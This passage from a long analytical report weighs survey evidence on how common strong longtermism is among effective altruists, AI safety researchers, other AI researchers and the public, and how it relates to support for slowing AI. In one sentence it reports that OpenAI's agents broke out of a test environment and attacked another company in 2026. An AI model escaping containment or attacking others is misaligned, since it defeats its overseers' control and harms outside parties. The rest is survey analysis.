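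Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so Rethink Priorities cannot survey a random sample. People hear about the survey through the movement's own channels and decide whether to answer. Rethink Priorities has warned, in *FTX community response survey results*, that this probably overrepresents people who say they are highly involved in effective altruism. The number of people who rated causes fell from about 3,000 in 2022 to about 1,850 in 2024.

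### Agreement with strong longtermism

Since 2022 Rethink Priorities has asked people whether they agree that, for anyone trying to do good, effects on the very long-term future are "the most important consideration". This statement is close to the definition of strong longtermism, so someone who holds only weak longtermism should disagree with it.

In 2022, 46% agreed, 37% disagreed and about 17% were neutral. The answers had two peaks, at "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree". The 2024 answers also had two peaks, and their average was roughly neutral, about 0.1 points lower than in 2022 on a five-point scale.

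Strong longtermism is a common view among effective altruists, but a large minority reject it. The neutral average therefore does not mean that most members have no opinion.

Other questions have produced quite different figures. In 2020, 68.5% of respondents agreed with an explicit statement of longtermism and 17.7% disagreed. Rethink Priorities describes its 2022 question as new, so the difference between 2020 and 2022 may come from the wording and is not good evidence that support fell. In 2019, when respondents had to pick one broad cause, 40.8% picked the long-term future.

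### How members would divide resources

In 2024 Rethink Priorities also asked what share of effective altruism's resources should go to each of four categories. Ballan reports that people gave an average of 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term causes that help humans, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals and 10.0% to everything else.

These figures add up to 105.9%, and the published text does not explain why. The problem is probably the 10.0% for other causes. The other three averages add up to 95.9%, which would leave about 4% for that category, and the same three averages for highly engaged respondents leave about 5%. Perhaps Rethink Priorities averaged the category only over people who entered a number for it. Scaling all four figures down to add up to 100% gives 33%, 35%, 23% and 9%. Either way, the figures for longtermist causes and near-term human causes are almost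 equal.

The overall split between longtermist and near-term human causes was nearly even, but it differed greatly by engagement. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. Engagement predicted these choices far better than age, gender, ethnicity or student status.

The survey's averages depend on how many highly engaged people answer it. They imply that about 57% of the 2024 respondents were highly engaged. If, for example, only a quarter of all effective altruists are highly engaged, and the two groups otherwise answer as they did in the survey, the true averages would be about 32% for longtermist causes and 42% for near-term human causes. Nobody knows the real proportion, but the published average probably overstates the whole movement's longtermism somewhat. The higher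 figure for highly engaged respondents is a better guide to the views of the movement's active core.

Individuals also varied a great deal. Every category had a few people who gave it everything and others who gave it nothing.

### Changes since 2015

The longest series of results comes from a question in which respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. In 2015, global health and poverty was clearly rated highest. The ratings of most causes rose until 2020 and have since diverged. AI risk and animal welfare have both risen steadily since they first appeared in the survey, and are the only causes whose ratings have increased since 2022.

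By 2024 AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty. About 70% of respondents rated each as a top or near-top priority, and 35% called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. Biosecurity, which includes preventing engineered pandemics, was a top or near-top priority for 62% but a top priority for only 15%. Animal welfare was a top priority for 21%. Climate change was a top or near-top priority for 35%, while 38% thought it should get few resources or none.

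Each survey reaches a different set of people, so these averages can change without anyone changing their mind. For example, people who care most about poverty may have left while people who fear AI joined. But some of the change seems to come from people changing their minds. In 2019 Rethink Priorities asked people whether they had switched causes since joining the movement. Of those who had, 57% previously favoured global poverty, and most of the switchers seemed to have moved towards the long-term future.

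Between 2022 and 2024, respondents gave AI risk a higher priority, while agreement with the longtermism statement fell slightly. This fits poorly with the view that longtermism drives concern about AI. If people were coming to AI mainly through strong longtermism, one would expect both to rise. A simpler explanation is that AI systems improved quickly in those years, which gave people a reason to worry whatever they thought about distant generations. The changes are small, though, and the survey did not ask people why they had changed their ratings.

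### Engagement and leaving

Rethink Priorities also analysed the 2022 answers by which kind of cause each person rated highest. It counted AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential or long-term risks as longtermist, and global poverty, mental health and other near-term work as "neartermist". Some people rated causes of both kinds equally highly.

| Highest rating went to | All respondents | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
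|---|---|---|---|
| A longtermist cause but no neartermist one | 38% | 47% | 26% |
| A neartermist cause but no longtermist one | 21% | 13% | 31% |

One reader objected that the engagement scale favours longtermists. Its highest level mentions leading an EA group or working at an EA organisation, so someone who gives away much of a salary earned elsewhere, or who works for an ordinary development charity, may be rated as less engaged despite being just as committed. Moss agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment or impact, but said that other measures show the same pattern. Even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge leaned more towards longtermist causes than people who hadn't, which surprised him. This weakens the objection, because taking the pledge doesn't require a job in the movement.

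The pattern may arise because people become more longtermist as they get more involved and meet the arguments, or because people who dislike longtermism drift away. One forum user said that many people they knew had lost interest partly because of what they saw as an obsession with "motivated speculation". Moss thought it quite possible that such departures explain part of the pattern. In 2019, differing views about causes were the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in effective altruism. In *EA Survey 2022*, people who rated longtermist causes further above neartermist ones were more satisfied with the community. But these results come from people who still answer the survey, so they can't show how many others have left.

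Rethink Priorities asked about dissatisfaction more directly between December 2023 and January 2024, about a year after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. Of 398 respondents, 304 gave reasons for being dissatisfied. Of these, 16% (about 49 people, or 12% of the whole sample) named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as a very important reason. Slightly more named the choice of causes in general (22%, with a lot of overlap), leadership (20%), diversity and inclusion (19%) or scandals (18%).

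These figures show that some members share the outside critics' complaint, but they are a poor measure of how many do, because Rethink Priorities did not ask everyone whether the focus on AI was excessive. Respondents wrote whatever came to mind, so someone who thought the focus excessive but was angrier about FTX might have mentioned only FTX.

### The dispute over AE Studio's survey

AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists in 2024. It used posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong to recruit people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and offered to donate $40 for each eligible reply.

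About 30% of respondents agreed that they viewed effective altruism's shift towards longtermist causes positively, and about 35% disagreed. About 25% thought longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, while about 45% did not. Respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk and other existential risks, although most found AI risk at least somewhat promising.

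AE Studio also asked respondents to predict how the community as a whole would answer. They expected more than 40% to agree with each statement about longtermist causes, and they expected AI and existential risk to be rated the most promising causes. Active members therefore overestimated how longtermist their peers were. AE Studio suggested that they might be judging the community by what its largest funders pay for. Outside critics could easily make the same mistake.

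AE Studio concluded that effective altruists have "lukewarm" views about longtermism. David Moss argued instead that they are divided, with highly engaged members favouring longtermist causes and less engaged members favouring near-term ones. Cameron Berg of AE Studio replied that this division could not explain his results, because almost everyone in his sample was highly engaged.

Moss replied that the EA Survey reaches more active people than AE Studio's survey did. It included over 500 people who worked for EA organisations and about 800 who were doing direct work on some cause, and both groups ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. A lack of involvement among the EA Survey's respondents therefore can't explain the difference. AE Studio gave technical alignment researchers a separate survey, which may explain some of the difference, because its EA sample left out many of the people most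 likely to put AI first, and the EA Survey includes them.

The two organisations also asked different questions. Berg noted that someone can call every cause "very promising" but cannot sensibly make every cause the top priority. Moss agreed this could explain part of the gap, and thought "promising" might suggest something new and undeveloped. That might help explain the high ratings for animal welfare, but he admitted it hardly fits global health, which is long established.

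Moss pointed out that people who put longtermist causes first might still have no opinion about what the community should do, or might think its leaders had handled the shift towards longtermism badly. They might also reject a "primary focus" because they want effective altruism to stay open to every cause. These are reasonable readings of AE Studio's questions, but they remain guesses because AE Studio did not ask people to explain their answers.

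Berg thought that Moss's figures on dissatisfaction supported AE Studio, since people complained about too much attention to AI and too little to animals and global health. Moss answered that very few people complained about neglected causes. Among 38 people who criticised the choice of causes without mentioning AI, eight mentioned animals and four mentioned global poverty. But he accepted that in both surveys at least a significant minority thought the community had moved too far towards AI and longtermism.

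Berg and Moss ended up disagreeing less than the words "lukewarm" and "divided" suggest. Berg said he would have written "divided" if the responses to his survey had shown two peaks, but they had one, slightly on the negative side. He also said he would give more weight to Moss's results when deciding what to do, because Moss had a larger sample and asked more precise questions about resources.

Moss makes the stronger case about what effective altruists believe, because his longtermism question is about the moral view itself, about ten times as many people answered it, and he could compare members at different levels of involvement. AE Studio's data are more useful for judging whether active members welcome how the movement has changed. With 250 people, the gap between 30% and 35% could easily be chance, so the answers to that question are roughly tied. The gap between 25% and 45% is too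 large to be chance, although the respondents were volunteers from two online forums and may not represent active members in general. Both results can be true, because a person can be a longtermist and still not want longtermism to dominate effective altruism.

### Inferring moral views from causes

Most of these surveys record which causes people favour, but someone who fears an AI catastrophe soon can rank AI risk first without being a longtermist. Forum user Yarrow raised this problem when the 2024 results came out. Another reader had objected to the 2022 analysis, arguing that longtermism is a justification for working on certain causes and that using it as the name for a list of causes could mislead people.

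The 2022 figures show how large the error could be. About 64% of respondents gave their highest rating to at least one longtermist cause, but only 46% agreed with the longtermism statement. If much the same people answered both questions, at least 18% of respondents favoured such a cause without accepting strong longtermism. That is more than a quarter of those the analysis would count as favouring longtermist causes, and the true share will be higher, because some people who agreed with the statement will have given their highest rating to something else.

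Moss replied to Yarrow that the 2024 analysis had not classified any cause as longtermist. He also offered evidence that AI risk and longtermism are connected. People who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category when they divided up resources, and people who agreed with the longtermism statement tended to give AI risk a higher priority.

The resource allocations are weak evidence of longtermism, because the category's full name was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Someone who wanted to fund AI safety purely for the sake of people alive today would naturally have put the money in that category.

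The longtermism statement provides better evidence because it does not mention AI or any other cause. In 2022 the correlation between agreeing with the statement and preferring longtermist to neartermist causes was 0.457. Moss called this relationship strong, though the written report describes it as moderate. Squaring the correlation shows that agreement with the statement can account for about 21% of the variation in people's preferences. The real link is probably somewhat stronger, because a single question measures a belief imprecisely, but other factors could still explain much of the variation.

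Other answers suggest what these might be. Being comfortable with projects that have a low probability of success but a high impact predicted a preference for longtermist causes about as well as agreement with the longtermism statement did. People who prioritised AI risk were also less willing to defer to mainstream experts. Agreement with the longtermism statement had little connection with support for work on biosecurity or nuclear security. Engineered pandemics are a standard example of an existential risk, so if strong longtermism alone determined which causes people chose, it should have predicted support for biosecurity too. Moss thinks the division between the two groups of causes has more to do with what people count as good evidence than with their attitudes to the near or distant future.

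Strong longtermism therefore predicts support for AI safety among effective altruists, as the critics would expect, but it is far from the only reason for that support.

### Leaders

Leaders of effective altruist organisations have more influence on what the movement does than ordinary members do. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 people at a meeting of such leaders said they would give an average of 45.2% of resources to longtermist causes. The figure was much higher in a survey before the previous year's meeting, in which the 38 people who answered the question on resources would give about 65% to reducing existential risk, including 47% for AI, and another 9% to improving the long-term future in other ways.

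| Group | Existential risk and other longtermist work | Near-term, humans | Near-term, animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, 2023 (38 people) | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| Leaders, 2024 (25 people) | 45% | 23% | 24% |
| Members, winter 2023–24 (about 600 people) | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| Members, 2024 (about 1,850 people) | 35% | 37% | 24% |

*(The winter figures add together separate answers for AI and other existential risks, and for farmed and wild animals. Not everyone in the member surveys answered the question on resources.)*

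Leaders may not have changed their minds between 2023 and 2024. The organisers chose the 2024 guests with a particular focus on branding and funding, respondents had half an hour to complete the survey, and the questions were different. There were so few respondents that a few different guests could change the average considerably, since individual answers for longtermist causes ranged from about 25% to 80% in 2024.

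The choice of invitees has affected these surveys before. In *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*, which covers a similar event in 2019, an organiser conceded that the event "did skew longtermist". Critics on the forum complained that most of the organisations surveyed worked on longtermism or existential risk, and that people who promoted global health had historically not been invited. This skew makes the results a poor estimate of what all leaders think. It also supports the critics, since inviting mostly longtermists to a meeting about the movement's direction gives them more influence over that direction.

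Rethink Priorities compared leaders' answers from 2019 and 2024. The leaders gave AI safety a similar share of resources in both years, but the share for global health rose from 10.9% to 16.2% and the share for farm animal welfare from 9.5% to 15.2%. The 26.8% that leaders gave AI safety in 2024 was fairly close to the 23.2% that ordinary members gave it in the winter survey.

In 2024 the leaders were also more doubtful than in 2023 about promoting AI safety ahead of other EA ideas, and on average they leaned slightly against it. They agreed most strongly with the statement that AI safety work should include many more people who are not effective altruists. They also favoured separate student groups for AI safety and effective altruism, and thought that most publicity about AI should leave out effective altruist ideas. If more people from outside effective altruism join AI safety work, surveys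 of effective altruists will be a weaker guide to the moral views of the people who do that work.

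## Surveys of AI safety researchers, other AI researchers and the public

The surveys of effective altruists can't show whether AI safety has an unusually large share of strong longtermists, because some AI safety researchers and most other AI researchers have no connection to the movement. Several organisations have surveyed AI safety specialists, other AI researchers and the public since 2023. But they have mostly asked how dangerous AI is and how fast it should advance, and have seldom asked about future generations.

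### AI safety researchers

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers a 2024 survey of effective altruists and a companion survey of about 125 technical alignment researchers. Over 60% of the researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". The researchers also generally thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed before AGI arrives. Most did not expect AGI within five years, although they predicted that their colleagues did.

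AE Studio recruited almost all of the respondents through the same two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. One commenter had abandoned the questionnaire because it was too long, and suspected that the people who finished it were mostly junior and less involved. AE Studio answered that the questionnaire took about 15 minutes, that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work, and that about 75% had been doing that work for over a year. At least one person from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research took part.

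This is a fair answer to the worry about amateurs, but the choice of forums is a bigger problem for measuring how common longtermism is. An academic who came to AI safety from machine learning and reads neither forum was unlikely to hear about the survey. Such people are probably less longtermist than the forums' regular readers, so if the survey had asked about longtermism, the results would probably have overstated how common it is in the field.

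AE Studio reported answers about longtermism only for the effective altruists. It did measure the alignment researchers' moral attitudes, with a questionnaire that scores traditionalism, compassion and liberty (individual freedom and resistance to government control). They scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, though lower than the effective altruists, and leaned slightly towards liberty. AE Studio then built a statistical model to predict their other opinions from their moral and psychological scores, and the liberty score was the most useful for predicting their answer about a pause. Attitudes to government may therefore matter a good deal to views on a pause, but AE Studio did not score concern for future generations as a moral attitude.

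The alignment researchers also discounted the future very little, which AE Studio thought made sense for "rationalist longtermist thinkers". But respondents were choosing between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum weeks or months later. Someone willing to wait three months for an extra $20 may still not care about people born centuries from now.

Leaders in the field answered different questions in February 2026, before a meeting on existential risk, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. When asked where more resources should go, 43 of the 59 chose preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, they also wanted more work on "better futures", the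 longtermist priority that MacAskill has promoted, and slightly less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI.

The support for better futures is weak evidence of longtermism, since most of the benefit of such work would go to later generations, but the organisers did not ask about moral views. One critic complained that the guests came largely from one cluster of like-minded organisations, which the critic guessed accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Other clusters include MIRI and the campaigners for a pause, so the answers are a poor guide to the views of the people who make the strictest proposals.

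*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier survey, conducted when the public debate about a pause was just beginning. Of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied (55%), by far the highest response rate of any expert survey in this section. Nearly all the respondents (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a system, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. On average, experts at the companies agreed with the 50 proposed practices more strongly than academics did. None of the most popular practices would delay AI development for years, and people can support all of them whatever they think about the far future. Apart from the practices, Schuett and colleagues asked respondents only about their gender and employer.

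The LessWrong census, a regular survey of the forum's readers, asks about moral theory. Consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its results, has usually been the most popular answer by a wide margin. But consequentialists are not necessarily longtermists, and most of the forum's readers do not work on AI safety.

### Safety researchers beside other AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which safety researchers and other AI experts rated the same statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied.

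| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

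The gap of 1.7 points on whether people overstate catastrophic risks is too large to be chance, even though few safety researchers contributed to it. They made up 9.3% of the respondents, and every average in their column is a multiple of one seventh (1.57 is 11 divided by 7), so the column almost certainly comes from seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, so they may not be typical of the field.

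Most of these statements concern facts, such as how far away AGI is and whether an off switch would work. The statement about the welfare of AIs is a moral one, and the safety researchers did take a broader view than the others of whose interests might count. But Field found that people's answers to it had little connection with their other beliefs, including their beliefs about risk. In this sample, at least, having a wide circle of moral concern did not go with fearing AI. (Field did not ask about future people.)

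Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. About 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, and it could also arise because people who fear AI read more about it. The experts' views hardly changed after Field had them read a short passage about the dangers of AI, which is slight evidence against ignorance as the explanation.

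Field also asked when people should build AGI and offered "never" as an answer. The safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", which fits a long pause better than a permanent ban.

### What AI researchers in general expect

The largest body of evidence on how AI researchers see extinction comes from a series of surveys that Katja Grace has led for AI Impacts. She ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). Respondents who received one version gave a median probability of 5%, and an average of 16.2%, that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species.

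AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but only published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment had doubled to 10%, and the average was about 18%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

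Nine out of ten people invited to the AI Impacts survey did not respond, so its result depends on whether those who did were unusually worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend a Harvard discussion of the subject gave an average of 50.5% in answer to a similar question, which shows how much an interested audience can differ. AI Impacts used a much better method, inviting researchers based on where they had published. The bias could also run the other way, because expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns. AI Impacts itself thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

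The wording of survey questions affects the results at least as much as who replies. The same respondents' answers implied a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2098. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation consists of tasks. A probability of extinction from the same survey may depend just as much on how the question was worded.

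Surveys also define "catastrophe" differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. There, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. But because the forecasts cover only five years, they show that many experts fear large harms to people who are already alive.

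AI Impacts also asked which global rate of progress over the next five years would make the researchers most optimistic. About 34% chose faster progress, 29% the current rate and 34% slower progress. Support for a "much slower" rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. If mostly the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of respondents gave a 10% chance or more of extinction or disempowerment and still did not prefer slower progress. A p(doom) of 10% is therefore not enough to make someone want AI slowed, which is consistent with the break-even calculations for living people.

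Opinion may have moved since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. A real shift would not be surprising given two events described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*: in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and in September the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace. But the rise from 34% to over half may partly reflect a change of question, since the earlier figure came from asking which pace would make respondents most optimistic, not which policy they favoured.

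### How 3% and 51% can both be right

Another large survey seems to contradict this. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). In June and July 2024, the University College London team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and 7.6% responded. The team analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to the question about their greatest worry.

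The two surveys asked different questions. A researcher might be sure that AI will spread misinformation and put the chance of extinction at 10%. She would give AI Impacts that probability, but if University College London asked for her greatest worry, she might well say misinformation, because it is already happening. If all AI researchers answered this way, AI Impacts would find that all of them gave extinction at least a 10% chance, and University College London would find that none of them named it.

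Portfolio reports that 83% of the researchers in AI Impacts' sample thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet about half of the sample gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

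The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers, which Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says she and her colleagues did by hand. She writes that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The exact shares were 3.4% for existential risk and 4.0% for alignment and control. Adding the smaller categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to 12%, though the true share may be lower because one answer could count in up to three of these categories. Some people who wrote "malicious use" may also have had an engineered pandemic in mind, but Karanam says that few of them gave specific examples.

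According to Karanam's subtitle, the survey suggests researchers are *not* concerned about the existential threat. The data do not support that, because a person can be concerned about several things and name only one. O'Donovan and colleagues more convincingly criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to forecast something nobody knows how to forecast. A researcher who has never thought about extinction may write "10%" because the form requires a number.

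The gap between the surveys gives some support to that criticism. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, far worse than almost anything misinformation could do. Someone who took the number at face value and ranked worries by expected harm would put extinction first, even on a person-affecting view. Most AI researchers evidently do not rank their worries this way, or do not hold their estimates very firmly.

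Strong longtermists would have even more reason to name extinction, which allows a rough estimate of how common they are. Suppose that half of all AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, that strong longtermists are as likely as anyone else to do so, and that all strong longtermists who do so name one of the worries that make up the 12%. Then at most about 24% of AI researchers are strong longtermists, compared with the 46% of effective altruists who accepted a statement of the view in 2022. The estimate combines two samples, and some longtermists might name the concentration of power instead. Still, it is some evidence for part of the critics' claim, that effective altruists are unusually likely to hold this view compared with other people who know about AI.

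### The public and legal academics

The public is more pessimistic about AI than the researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks were greater than its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. In the British survey, 36% of the public expected AI to have no positive impact on people's lives, a view that fewer than 1% of the researchers shared.

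SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll for Yahoo News in October 2025, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Most AI researchers would not call a 10% chance "likely", so the public seems more pessimistic than the researchers. But ticking "somewhat likely" takes little thought, and 85% of the chatbot users in the same poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

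The public holds this pessimism despite expecting slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI will reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037.

Majorities have also told pollsters that they want AI slowed. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 51% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults, of whom 64% thought either that nobody should build superhuman AI until developers prove it safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for such a policy, so its choice of wording deserves some suspicion. (Polls that readers choose to answer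 are much weaker evidence. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites one in which 46% of *Live Science* readers wanted AI development halted.)

These polls did not ask whether supporters were longtermists, but the results show that many people want superintelligence delayed without being strong longtermists. Even if strong longtermism were as common among American adults as it is among effective altruists (46%), and every strong longtermist supported the restriction in the 2025 poll, at least 18% of adults, or tens of millions of people, would support it without holding that view. The real number is surely higher, because there is no reason to think strong longtermism is nearly that common among the public.

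Longtermism could still be what persuades a particular group to support restrictions, even if most people support them without it. People can also favour a delay in a poll without giving anything up. Someone who favours delay when a pollster mentions only safety might change their mind on hearing that a ten-year delay could make a cure for cancer come too late for a parent. The polls show that the public supports restrictions in principle, but not how long a delay people would accept if it meant that some people died.

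Concern for future generations is also common outside effective altruism, at least in its weaker form. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed more than 500 legal academics in 2021, mostly at law schools in the English-speaking world. On average, respondents thought the law should give people living more than a hundred years from now much more protection than it does. Surveys of the public also find wide agreement that distant people matter, though Moss's warning about wording applies to these surveys. The survey of legal academics is good evidence that ordinary longtermism has support well beyond AI safety, but it is not good evidence of similar support for strong longtermism.

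### Comparing the groups

| Group | Estimate of extinction or a similar catastrophe | Support for slowing AI | Agreement with strong longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers, 2024 (about 125) | No figure | Over 60% | No figure |
| Leaders on existential risk, 2026 (59) | Median 25% | No figure | No figure |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (1,580) | Median 10% | 34% | No figure |
| US public, 2025 (1,770 and 2,000) | 53% think it likely | 64% | No figure |
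| Effective altruists, 2022 | No figure | No figure | 46% |

*(The questions differ between rows. The public's answers come from two separate polls.)*

In surveys taken at about the same time, AI safety researchers supported slowing AI more than other AI researchers did. The gap may be wider than the table suggests, because "pausing or dramatically slowing" is closer to the "much slower" progress that only 9% of AI researchers preferred. Safety researchers' views on this question are closer to the public's than to those of other AI researchers.

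The leaders on existential risk also gave a higher probability of disaster than AI researchers did. This is to be expected, because people who think AI is safe seldom choose to work on preventing AI catastrophes. Those higher estimates could explain why more people in AI safety want a pause, whatever their moral views.

### The survey that would settle it

None of these surveys covered both AI safety researchers' concern for the far future and the policies they support. AE Studio's survey came closest, but its moral questions were about values other than concern for the far future. AE Studio has published the anonymised data.

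A better survey would ask both safety researchers and other AI researchers whether they accept the EA Survey's statement of strong longtermism, what their p(doom) is, whether they support pauses of one year, ten years and indefinite length, and how much they expect each pause to cut the risk. The organisers could then group respondents by p(doom) and compare longtermists with the others in each group. For a ten-year pause, the earlier formula for people alive today predicts the following pattern.

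| p(doom) | Share of the risk that the pause must remove, if only people now alive count | Expected gap in support between strong longtermists and others |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | More than all of it | Large |
| 10% | About two-thirds | Large |
| 50% | About one-thirteenth | Small |
| 80% | About one-fiftieth | Very small |

By Bostrom's calculation, a strong longtermist with any p(doom) in the table would accept the ten-year pause if it cut existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. If the critics are right about the cause of extreme proposals, strong longtermists with a p(doom) of 10% should support the pause far more often than other people with the same p(doom). If fear of AI is the cause, support should rise steadily with p(doom) and differ little between longtermists and others. The survey needs the question about expected effects because longtermists may simply be more confident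 than others that pauses work.

Such a survey would need many more people than AE Studio reached. Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points takes about 100 people in each group, and four levels of p(doom) and two moral views make eight groups, so the survey would need about 800 people. Hardly any AI safety researchers would be in the top row, since even the least worried of the 59 leaders put the risk at 5%. The organisers would have to find people who think AI is probably safe among other AI researchers, and then ask whether the strong longtermists in that group want AI stopped anyway.

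## Experiments on how people judge human extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put the same moral question, a thought experiment adapted from Parfit, to both the general public and people devoted to reducing existential risk. None of the surveys above did this.

Participants read about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. They ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between nobody dying and 80% dying or between 80% dying and everyone dying. In Parfit's version, a nuclear war killed 99% of people. The psychologists lowered the figure to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

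On a person-affecting view, going from no deaths to 80% of people dying must be a greater loss than going from 80% to 100%, because the second step adds only a quarter as many deaths. Parfit thought the second step was the greater loss, since it also ends human history, but he expected most people to disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues say that people who agree with Parfit find extinction "uniquely bad".

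Each participant saw one of up to five versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing anyone. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from losing most of its members but would have no future if everyone died. In the last, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it went extinct.

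| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*(Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people.)*

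The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in a different order, who made up between 8% and 34% of participants, depending on the group. Counting them as not finding extinction uniquely bad lowers the British figures to 19% for the plain version, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the very good future, but the pattern stays the same.

Schubert and colleagues recruited the people in the last column through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, and kept only those who named existential risk as their most important cause. Only 28 of them answered the plain version of the question, so the true share could plausibly be from about 68% to 94%. Even 68% would be about three times the British figure. Many people in the sample had probably seen Parfit's example before, since it is standard in writing on existential risk. The study also did not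 specifically recruit AI safety researchers, and some participants may have worried most about pandemics or nuclear war.

### Values or attention

The British public and the existential risk group differed by 62 percentage points on the plain version. This may be because the two groups value different things, or because only one of them was thinking about the future when it answered.

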